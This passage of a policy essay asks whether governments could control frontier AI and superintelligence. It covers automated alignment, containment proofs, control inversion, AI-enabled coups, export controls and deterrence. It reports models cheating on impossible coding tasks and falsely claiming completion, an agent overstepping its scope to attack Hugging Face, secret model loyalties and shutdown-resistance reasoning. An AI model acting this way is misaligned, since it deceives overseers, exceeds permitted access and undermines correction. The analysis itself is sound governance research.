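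Legal control would support this process. A government that could order a company to stop could also make it take smaller steps between models, keep the old model running to monitor the new one, and finish fixing each model before starting the next. Alignment would not have to be perfect at first, because the developer could correct faults as they appeared. Developers have done this with their models so far, but most of the faults were easy to see once somebody looked.

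This argument is good as long as someone can tell whether the latest model is well aligned. If a faulty model passes its tests, it will grade, monitor and repair the next one, and keeping the steps between models small will not help.

### Where human checking runs out

Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have made the strongest case that control of one generation of AI does not pass to the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a plan in which each generation of AI agents works with human researchers to align the next and assess whether it is safe, with the agents doing more of the work over time. The hope is that each generation can align the next as long as the gap in capability between them stays small.

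Bowkis and colleagues think this could fail even if no agent ever schemes against its developer. Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear answers, but others need judgment, such as deciding how much an honesty test with artificial scenarios reveals about how a model would behave with real power. People make systematic errors on some of these questions. Agents that learn from human approval will then make the mistakes that people tend to miss, since reviewers will have corrected the others. The agents may also make mistakes so unlike human ones that no reviewer thinks to look for them.

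AI models already produce convincing work that is wrong. In developers' own tests, cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29 per cent of the time. People can usually catch this today because they can check the program.

Combining the evidence is a separate problem. Suppose ten studies conclude that a new model is safe, and each had a 20 per cent chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe one. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten would clear an unsafe model would be about one in ten million. But if copies of the same model wrote all ten studies and relied on the same assumption, and that assumption had a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance of a unanimous mistake could be about 10 per cent. Ten favourable studies would then be little better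 evidence than one. More AI-written research could make this worse, since people would have less time to look for what the studies have in common.

Other sciences recover from such mistakes because later experiments expose them. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until the evidence went against it. Alignment researchers may not be able to correct a mistake that leads a company to release a dangerous system. The argument that a successor is safe may also eventually rely on concepts no person can follow, and human approval would then add nothing to the AI's own assessment.

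Bowkis and colleagues hope the plan can still work, either because agents that do well on questions people can check will also do well on those they can't, or because people can break hard questions into easier ones. Neither approach has solved the problem yet. In Engels and colleagues' experiments, debate judges improved as their general ability increased, which gives some support to the second idea. But a judge only has to decide who won, whereas an official who approves a new model has to weigh many overlapping pieces of evidence.

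If Bowkis and colleagues are right, a government might not notice when it lost control of conduct. Officials would receive a long, favourable safety assessment written by an AI, find no error in it and approve the next model. They would still have the legal power to refuse, but to use it well they would need a rule set in advance. For example, the rule could bar companies from training a successor unless outside experts can follow and reproduce the main steps of the assessment without help from the AI that wrote it. Companies would object that such a rule could stop development while foreign rivals continued.

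## Would a superintelligence obey the state that held its predecessors?

Suppose a government owns the leading AI company, the data centres and the weights of every earlier model, and nobody else is building anything comparable. Its engineers then train a superintelligence. In a Mises Wire article, Smith doubted that such a system would stay loyal to the government. Loyalty is a human idea, so it is more practical to ask whether the system would obey officials, including when they told it to stop.

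Many people assume that somebody else is handling the problem of controlling AI. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes policymakers who believe that the companies have their AI under control, and people in the industry who believe that regulation will fix the problem. A government that owned the company would be both developer and regulator, so it would have nobody else to rely on.

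A state could try two kinds of method to control a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). One is to limit what the system can do, such as by cutting it off from the outside world, running it on poor hardware or setting triggers that shut it down. The other is to shape its goals. Complete isolation would be the safest, but a state that never let the system communicate with anyone would get nothing from it. If officials act on the system's advice, it affects the world through them.

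### The computability argument

To use a superintelligence safely, officials would like to be able to check in advance whether it will harm people. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no such check can exist. The paper builds on Alan Turing's proof, from the 1930s, that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running the program is not always enough to find out, because one that is still going after a year might stop the next day.

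The argument has six steps:

1. Suppose that someone has written a checker that always finishes and always says correctly whether a given program will harm people.
2. Choose any program T and an input for it.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on that input, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful once T has stopped.
4. The new program harms people if T stops, and only if T stops.
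5. Give the new program to the checker. Its answer also tells you whether T stops.
6. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program and input, so the checker cannot exist.

For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and open a dam's gates if it finds one. To clear this program, the checker would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that no such number exists.

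*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a version closer to a regulator's problem. A model that contained a copy of the official checker could run the copy on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicted, so the checker would be wrong whether it passed or failed the model.

The proof is sound, but it covers less than the title of the 2021 paper suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that the proof is about a procedure that works for all programs, whereas officials need to judge one particular program. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved. Even the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that powerful AI is uncontainable, accepts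 in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof applies only to arbitrary programs.

The proof also allows for a cautious checker. A licensing office could approve only systems that had been proven safe. It would reject many harmless systems, perhaps nearly all of them, but it would not have to judge every program correctly.

Alfonseca and colleagues expected this kind of reply. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program and take the state of the world as its input, so methods that work for train-scheduling software would not help. CSER answers that engineers could build a system that surpasses people without letting it run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, but people have reasons for what they choose to work out. CSER's argument is logically stronger, though CSER concedes that a complex system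 may still be unpredictable in practice.

Melo and colleagues describe a design that would be easier to verify. A separate program checks each of the model's answers before release and replaces any it flags as harmful with a harmless one. This works if the model always finishes its calculation and the checking program is always right. Melo and colleagues would ensure that the calculation finishes by making the system stop after a fixed number of steps. For the checking program to be right, somebody would have to define harm in code, which is the hardest part. The guarantee can also fail for an agent, because a program that checks one answer at a time may miss harm caused by several answers together.

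Officials could not test every input instead. An input of 100 bits, about a dozen letters of text, has 2^100 possible values. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 40 trillion years. Other methods can prove properties of a network without trying every input, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites results that even simple properties of common neural networks are very hard to verify in the worst case. Großmann adds that these results do not make every system hard to check.

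A state that wanted a superintelligence it could check would have to make that a requirement from the start of the design. Having today's language models does not bring the state much closer, since their developers did not design them to allow proofs about their behavior.

### Speed, complexity and dependence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues more broadly that people could not keep meaningful control of a superintelligence. *Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) defines such control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. If a superintelligence had different aims from people's, they would be in a contest with something faster and better at strategy. Even if it had the right aims, they could not follow what it was doing. Meanwhile, competition would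 push them to delegate more and more to it.

Aguirre compares the person in charge to a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the company's speed. The staff would do 50 days of work in each of the executive's working days, and nearly two years of work during a two-week holiday. The executive would have to rely on the staff's summaries, and could lose track of the business even if every employee was honest.

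A government could make the system wait for permission before acting. Officials would still make the decisions, but the government would lose much of the system's speed, which may be why it wanted a superintelligence. In a war or a financial crisis, officials would be tempted to grant permission in advance. The argument is weaker for a system that designs drugs for people to test, because nothing happens until they act.

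Aguirre concludes that whoever builds a superintelligence first would not possess it for long, if at all. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, thought the essay touched on some of the hardest parts of AI safety, although he co-founded one of the companies in the race. Aguirre accepts that developers could in theory keep control by building formally verified systems and expanding their abilities gradually, but this would require an almost complete reversal of current priorities. A government that owned the only project could order that reversal, while a company with rivals close behind would find it much harder. This is an advantage of state control, as long as the state is not under pressure to hurry.

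Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, reached a similar conclusion in an essay on X on 22 November 2026. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than humans in every field. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he rejected any "handover" of society to AI and criticised colleagues who call superintelligence inevitable and think the only task is to make it safe. The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable", according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

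Wang was impressed by a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old mathematics problem, which Levent Alpoge had announced two days earlier after working with Claude. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports that independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid. It also notes that Wang does not say whether Meta is on the "default path" he wants the industry to leave.

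Wang runs a leading laboratory, so it matters that he doubts people could control what it is trying to build. But he offers little argument for the doubt, and nobody has a scale on which a system could be a thousand times smarter than a person. The proof is slight evidence against his view, because a mathematician worked with the model on a recognised problem, and other people and computers could check the result. Being brilliant at mathematics evidently does not make a model disobedient. Control is much harder, though, when a system acts in the world and nobody can check what it has done.

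### Would it have aims of its own?

People who expect disobedience usually argue that even a machine with no resentment of its owners would have reason to disobey, because almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and has more resources. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) therefore calls it a fallacy that people could switch off the system if things went wrong. A system told to cure a disease would fail if someone switched it off halfway, so it would have a reason to prevent this. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that once an unaligned superintelligence was running, nobody could regain control or change its goals.

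This reasoning applies to a system that pursues a long-term goal and plans around obstacles. A system that answers a question and then stops would have much less reason to resist. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* adds that a rational system would try to take over only if it saw a realistic chance of success. A state that held the hardware could reduce that chance by restricting the system's access to money, laboratories and networks. But a superintelligence would probably estimate its chances more accurately than the officials who set the restrictions. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to question whether a powerful AI would use its power against people at all.

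Current models already disobey without any apparent wish for power. Großmann quotes an OpenAI agent that wrote during the attack on Hugging Face that the exploit was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The agent understood the limit but carried on because it could not finish the task otherwise and because other agents were doing the same. A superintelligence could disobey a state in the same way unless its engineers found a way to train this behavior out.

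Obedience is also harder to define for a very capable system. In *Ant Aligned Humans*, Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who do what ants want, as the ants understand it. In one version, a disease spreads that the humans could have stopped if they had taken the time to learn about the world. A superintelligence that did only what officials could conceive of would waste most of its ability in the same way. If it instead worked out what officials would want with a better understanding, it would be making many of the decisions itself.

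### People already direct firms and states

The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has said that there are few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, replies that people already exert control over states and large corporations, which can do far more than any individual, but admits that this control is imperfect and depends on other powerful bodies. For instance, the European Union can make a social media company change its conduct when a single dissatisfied customer cannot.

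The comparison is useful because it shows which conditions make such control possible.

| What restrains a firm or state | Would it restrain a superintelligence? |
|---|---|
| Its own staff can refuse, resign or talk to outsiders | Only while it needs people to carry out its plans |
| It acts at roughly human speed | Only if it has to wait for human decisions |
| It depends on money, property and legal permission | Yes, while people control these and it cannot get round them |
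| Rivals of similar strength oppose it | Only if other AI systems are about as capable and do not collude with it |

A firm with 100,000 employees is also less united than it may seem. Its departments compete, its managers leave, and much of its knowledge never reaches the top. Copies of one AI system might coordinate much better. *On visions of a good future for humanity* describes a superintelligence that would surpass individuals, entire firms, and societies. Experience with controlling firms is weak evidence about whether a state could control such a system.

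Bowkis takes the comparison as a reason to set AI systems of similar ability against one another, as in debates before a human judge. Engels and colleagues' results suggest that even debate would be unreliable against a much stronger system. A government would need at least two independent systems to try this approach, so merging every laboratory into a single national project would remove one of its better options.

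### A powerful tool inside institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool and that people can keep it one without drastic measures. They reject the picture of a superintelligence that people either master or obey, and they distinguish what a system can do from the power it has. A company or ministry decides which accounts a system may use and which machines it may operate, and will normally trust it with important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. The essay recommends familiar methods from engineering and computer security, such as giving a system as little access as possible, monitoring it and installing automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, and more and more human work to consist of supervising it.

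*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) makes a related argument that officials could hold back a superintelligence they could not outthink by controlling its access to critical infrastructure. Even a brilliant system has to wait for experiments and permissions, and the waiting restricts a fast system more than a slow one. Suppose a project needs ten approvals that take three days each. If an ordinary team needs 300 days for the work itself, the approvals lengthen the project by a tenth. If an AI needs only three days, the approvals make the project eleven times as long. The paper acknowledges that the argument fails if the system gets round the controls before anyone can respond.

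This is the most promising reply, because it relies on powers that states have and does not assume the system is well behaved. It works best in medicine or aviation, where institutions are used to refusing new technology until they have evidence it is safe. It works less well where speed is an advantage. AI companies have let agents take over much of their own research within months, and OpenAI's agents found a way past the restrictions on their access.

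Armed forces are under similar pressure. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The US broadcaster VOA reported that neither government put this in a written statement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders might rely on AI recommendations under wartime pressure. A human would still approve each strike, but might rarely have the time or confidence to reject one.

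A national project would also lack one of the safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. When a company deploys an unreliable system, customers can leave and a regulator can step in. If the state builds the system, uses it and decides whether it is safe, someone outside the project must be able to object.

### Whose orders?

A perfectly obedient superintelligence would still need a way to determine whose orders to follow, because presidents, legislatures and courts often disagree and each can claim to speak for the state. The more reliably it obeys, the more it matters who gives the orders. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues in *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) that the basic danger is the power such a system gives to people, whether or not it escapes control.

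Rulers need many people to carry out their decisions, and those people sometimes refuse. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024, he sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, but many of them carried out their orders half-heartedly. Legislators got into the building and voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later said the quick vote was possible partly because of this reluctance.

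Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials, a small group would no longer need human cooperation to seize or keep power. They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could order that military and government AI be loyal to him personally. Someone with access to training could give a model a secret loyalty that inspectors miss. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack opponents.

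If a coup needed 100 officers, and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of obeying, all of them would obey in only about 0.6 per cent of cases. The true figure would be higher because officers influence one another. But 100 copies of the same model would probably all respond in the same way, and a ruler could find out how in advance by testing one of them. A secret loyalty might outlast the model that first had it, since a model that grades its successor's answers can pass on some of its own traits.

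Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that developers train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that no single person control the strongest systems. Armed forces could buy AI from several developers, so that one compromised model would not affect every unit. A model that refuses illegal orders would provide some of the protection that soldiers now provide when they are reluctant to join a coup. But it would also give its owner less control, and someone has to decide which orders are illegal. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over safeguards shows that officials may resent such limits even when nobody is planning a coup. If a state insisted on complete obedience, its AI would be less of a threat to it, but its leaders could more easily use that AI to seize power.

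### Authority without influence

A government can lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. A state needs workers who pay taxes, officials who run its services and soldiers who defend it, so it has reasons to keep them content. If AI did this work more cheaply, those reasons would weaken, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

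In the 2024 budget year, individual income and payroll taxes brought in about 84 per cent of US federal revenue. If most of that money came from a few AI companies instead, the government would have more reason to worry about the companies than about ordinary workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that are funded by oil and can neglect their citizens. Norway is an exception, because it already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and has kept them. This suggests that such neglect is avoidable, but that the institutions should be in place before the money arrives.

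Officials could lose influence as well. A minister who had to sign 2,000 AI-drafted decisions in an eight-hour day would have about 14 seconds for each. The minister could legally reject any of them, but would in practice sign nearly all. A ministry could handle fewer decisions or hire more people to read them, but it would then work more slowly than rivals that did neither.

Großmann similarly argues that well-aligned systems do not necessarily produce a good result together. Each system might help its own company or agency exactly as intended, while competition among them leaves everyone worse off. The case for gradual disempowerment is less certain than the arithmetic of a minister's day, because it depends mostly on comparisons and on predictions about how completely AI will replace people. But it describes a way a state could fail that no test of an individual model would detect.

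### Dividing control

Leicht thinks governments will take control of frontier AI despite critics' objections, because the security risks are real and modern states are powerful. He also thinks they could keep control, because whoever has the best AI can use it to watch for rival projects and monitor the production and use of chips, which would counteract the spread of cheaper methods. This assumes that the AI obeys the government. If it does, the people in charge could become very hard to remove.

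He therefore wants security measures that distribute power in three ways:

- between intelligence agencies and civilian ones
- between the executive and the legislature
- between the government and outside bodies

Under the first, a spy agency might test a model's hacking ability while a civilian agency decided who may use it. Under the second, a president might need the legislature's consent before restricting a whole class of models. Under the third, independent evaluators might be allowed to publish a warning that officials would rather keep quiet. All three would make it harder for one person to misuse the system, but they would also slow decisions in an emergency.

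Legal rights alone may not be enough to make the division work. According to *Liberty by Design*, an executive with superintelligence would be too strong for laws that depend on ordinary oversight, so legislatures and courts would need AI of their own. A parliamentary committee with 20 staff could hardly monitor a ministry that used millions of AI agents, but it might manage with comparable systems. It would also need to be sure that those systems did not secretly answer to the executive. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes treating AI itself as another actor in society, with checks and balances that let people, institutions and AI limit one another's power.

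Others would spread control much more widely. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* argues that individuals with powerful tools should direct superintelligence, and that neither it nor a small group of experts should decide what is best for humanity. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases may concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while governments neglect their defences against hacking. Wide access would make a domestic takeover harder, but the state would give up much of its control. Leicht expects security officials to refuse to allow this, since anyone who can download a model can train away its safeguards.

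Any division of control is easier to agree on early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that nearly everyone in the United States might now accept that no small group should be able to take over the government. Once it becomes clear who would gain from AI, those people will have a reason to resist limits and more power to do so.

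## Is one state's control enough?

A government could control every laboratory on its territory, and a superintelligence could still appear elsewhere. The successor argument rules this out by assuming that the state can control every route to superintelligence. For the United States, the most obvious route outside its control runs through China, where companies train models only months behind the American ones and often publish the weights.

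### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index to compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes its separate index for hacking. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has compared Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* covers the American testing centre's study of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* summarises Stanford's AI Index.

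| Who measured | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models in general, since January 2026 | 4 months behind on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models at hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months behind |
| British institute | Leading Chinese open-weight models and earlier closed ones | 4–7 months behind, against 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| American centre | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models in five subjects | About 8 months behind |
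| Stanford | Best American and Chinese models, March 2026 | American lead of 2.7 per cent |

Stanford calls the gap "effectively closed", but it measures the gap in test scores, while the others measure it in time. A small difference in score can take months to make up. If the best score on a test rises by half a per cent a month, a lead of 2.7 per cent equals more than five months of progress.

The measured gap also depends on which tests are used. DeepSeek presented its model as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but in the American centre's private tests it was closer to the older GPT-5. Developers can prepare a model for public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also warns that tests can overstate the gap when an open model is run through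 an outside hosting company, which may serve a degraded version. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, predicts that open models will stay closest to the frontier in coding, where developers have plenty of public data and can check answers automatically.

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before release and its Chinese rival releases at once, the true lead is three months longer than it looks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes President Trump's claim in September that America led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", which is much longer than the lead on any published measure. Later American releases might explain part of the difference.

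### Copies and imitations

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can save the files, pass them on and run them on a machine with no internet connection. The developer can't cut off access by closing an account or switching off a server. It can release a safer version, but nobody has to install it. A government could ban domestic companies from hosting or using the model. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Chinese developers fear such a ban in the United States. They would lose customers, but the ban would not affect copies in other countries.

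So when a government persuades a company to hold back a dangerous model, it only delays the danger. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. If open-weight models are six or seven months behind at hacking, a comparable one would appear around October or November, unless Mythos was an unusually large advance. Defenders can use those months to fix their software.

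Followers can also shorten the delay by distillation, which means training their own model on a leading model's answers. At $25 per million tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost only $50,000. The leader can block suspicious accounts and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, but it has to show customers the answers, and a competitor can pose as a customer. The copy may also lack the original's safeguards, because the company that trains it decides which answers to keep. Distillation can't take a follower past the model it copies, so it threatens a state's lead more than it helps anyone reach superintelligence first.

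### Chips beyond the border

American export controls on chips are the most serious attempt by any state to limit AI development in another. They also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so a Taiwanese factory may need Washington's permission to sell to a Chinese customer.

The controls began on 7 October 2022, and officials have revised them repeatedly as companies found ways round them. The first version identified restricted chips partly by how fast they exchanged data with other chips. In October 2023 the Commerce Department replaced that test with one for performance density, to stop buyers getting the same computing power from many smaller chips. The new rules also covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries and told officials to refuse licences for China by default, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).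 In December 2024 the department added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

These rules restricted chip sales but left Chinese companies free to rent chips abroad, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented chips could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh.

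There is also evidence of smuggling, though much of it is allegation. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies are barred from exporting to China. American officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, helped divert Nvidia chips. Megaspeed says it obeys the law. According to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies wanted to put the company on a trade blacklist but the Commerce Department had not done so.

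On 16 November 2026 the department released a rule to close the rental gap, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule can also apply to chips a data centre already has, if it later starts renting them to Chinese customers. Data centres that were already renting to them have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

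If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 750 chips need about 13 months for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years for one of 10^26. A Chinese company can therefore no longer legally rent enough chips at one site to train a frontier model quickly, and linked data centres count as one site. But it could apparently still rent 750 chips at each of several unconnected sites, which would be useful for experiments and for serving customers.

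The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion. American-owned sites there are exempt if monthly reports on the chips are filed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). At the same time, the government formally repealed a never-enforced Biden-era rule that would have controlled exports of some model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

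Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could put Chinese models up to nine months behind. That would matter, but it would only be a delay. Open models trail closed ones by eight points on Epoch AI's index. If doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, methods about 3.4 times as efficient would close the gap. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain each year, Chinese developers could reach today's frontier in a little over six months without any more chips, although the frontier would have moved on by then.

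The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Nvidia's H200 is the best chip Chinese companies can buy under licence, but Bessent says they have ordered few while they build up a domestic supply. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States can limit the scale of Chinese AI for some time, but it would lose much of that power once China could make enough good chips at home.

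### Staying ahead

Many people in Washington hope that a large enough lead would make other countries' projects matter less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China, because otherwise Chinese projects that have not slowed down will overtake them. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible.

Amodei asked for an extra year or two, but the published measures put America's lead over China at eight months or less. Even if the new controls widened it to nine months, America could not pause for a year and stay ahead unless China slowed down too.

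Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* makes a more political objection. People in Washington said they would accept a slower pace once America was further ahead, but nobody could say how far ahead was enough. Chinese models have trailed for the past year, yet Americans keep describing China as about to win, often because of patents or robots that have little to do with frontier AI. If fear determines how large a lead Americans want, no lead will be enough. Also, one popular way to increase the lead is to let AI speed up its own development, which a slowdown is supposed to prevent.

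The value of a lead depends on how fast AI improves. If software capability doubles every four months, a rival that follows the leader's path four months behind is always half as capable. But if each doubling is quicker than the last, as in Eth and Davidson's model with r = 2, the leader will have made ten doublings after 13 months and the rival only three, so the leader will be 128 times as capable. In that case a short lead might be decisive, provided the leading state's AI obeys it. Rivals can foresee this, and would have a strong reason to intervene before the final months.

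### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that this threat of intervention could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, doubts that people could control a superintelligence. They argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's project because the rival could dominate everyone else if it succeeds, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control of its AI.

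Each state would therefore spy on the other's AI projects. If it saw an attempt to gain dominance, it could warn the rival, then secretly disrupt the training run, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Knowing this, neither state would make the attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, because sabotage is relatively easy. To keep it stable, they recommend that states agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

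This would give several states a veto over a superintelligence without requiring them to trust one another. However, they would have to recognise when to use it. A nuclear test is hard to miss, but a training run that will lead to superintelligence may look much like one for the next commercial product. The American government has trouble finding out what American laboratories do internally, and a foreign intelligence agency will usually know less. If growth accelerates, the agency may also have only weeks to act.

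Sabotage is also a temporary remedy. A state can keep copies of its weights in many places, replace damaged machines, and put its next data centre underground. As methods become more efficient, it will need fewer chips, which are easier to hide.

Worse, a state could retaliate for sabotage that never happened. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company did not know for days who was responsible. If runaway American agents entered a Chinese military laboratory, officials in Beijing might reasonably take it for a deliberate attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that deterrence needs care. It may well make a government hesitate before openly racing for superintelligence, but it seems to depend too much on good information and calm judgment to be the only protection.

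### Are the reasons for racing reasons to stop?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions held by supporters of a race to superintelligence. They expect superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and they expect states to understand this and put their own survival first. The paper does not defend either assumption, but gives three reasons why anyone who holds both should oppose the race.

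One state's attempt to build a superintelligence could start a war. If the system could destroy an enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, a nuclear-armed enemy would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before anyone finished it. A system strong enough to defeat a great power would also be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. It would have to improve very quickly to give a decisive advantage, because rivals could keep up with slow progress, and control is hardest when improvement is quick. A government that did keep control would have overwhelming power over its own citizens.

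Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does, so agreements tend to collapse. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. The following scores, with higher numbers better for your own state, give an example:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
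|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 4 | 1 |
| You race | 3 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back gives you 4p + (1 − p) on average, and racing gives you 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is better if p is above 50 per cent. But if being left behind is a catastrophe that scores −5 instead of 1, p has to be above 87.5 per cent. States terrified of losing therefore need much stronger evidence that the rival is keeping its word, even if both sincerely want to stop.

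The argument is persuasive against people who want a race but take the risk of losing control seriously. Someone confident that a superintelligence would obey its owner would score racing alone higher, which could turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, which would make an agreement easier to verify. Such a clear separation looks less likely now. The companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to the public and also use them to build the next generation, often with the same kinds of chips. A state-run project might be more distinct, but an agreement would have to cover the companies too.

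### Agreeing not to build it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted an international agreement that would make such a promise binding. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold, and would monitor training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Members would move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into declared sites. A training run on 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the owner of a small, undeclared cluster could not quickly break the limit.

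The draft also restricts research, because more efficient methods would gradually make a limit on chips ineffective. This is the most intrusive part of the plan. Inspectors can count chips, but to enforce a ban on better algorithms they would have to know what scientists are working on, and the ban could cover many useful discoveries in computing.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, and his co-authors made a similar proposal in *A Narrow Path* (2024). They want countries to prevent superintelligence for 20 years and use that time to build international institutions and learn to make AI safe. Other proposals would allow a single international project and forbid the rest. That would satisfy people who want the benefits of superintelligence, but the project's members would have to agree on who gives the superintelligence orders.

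Critics such as Winter and Bullock call a ban premature, partly because they expect work to continue in authoritarian states. That objection is strong against a ban by one country or a group of democracies, but weaker against the institute's draft, which includes China and would not rest on trust alone. Waiting also may not make a ban easier. Governments would know more about the dangers, but they would find a ban harder to enforce because methods would be more efficient and chips more plentiful. If they think they may ever want a ban, they should at least develop ways to check compliance now.

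### How could anyone check?

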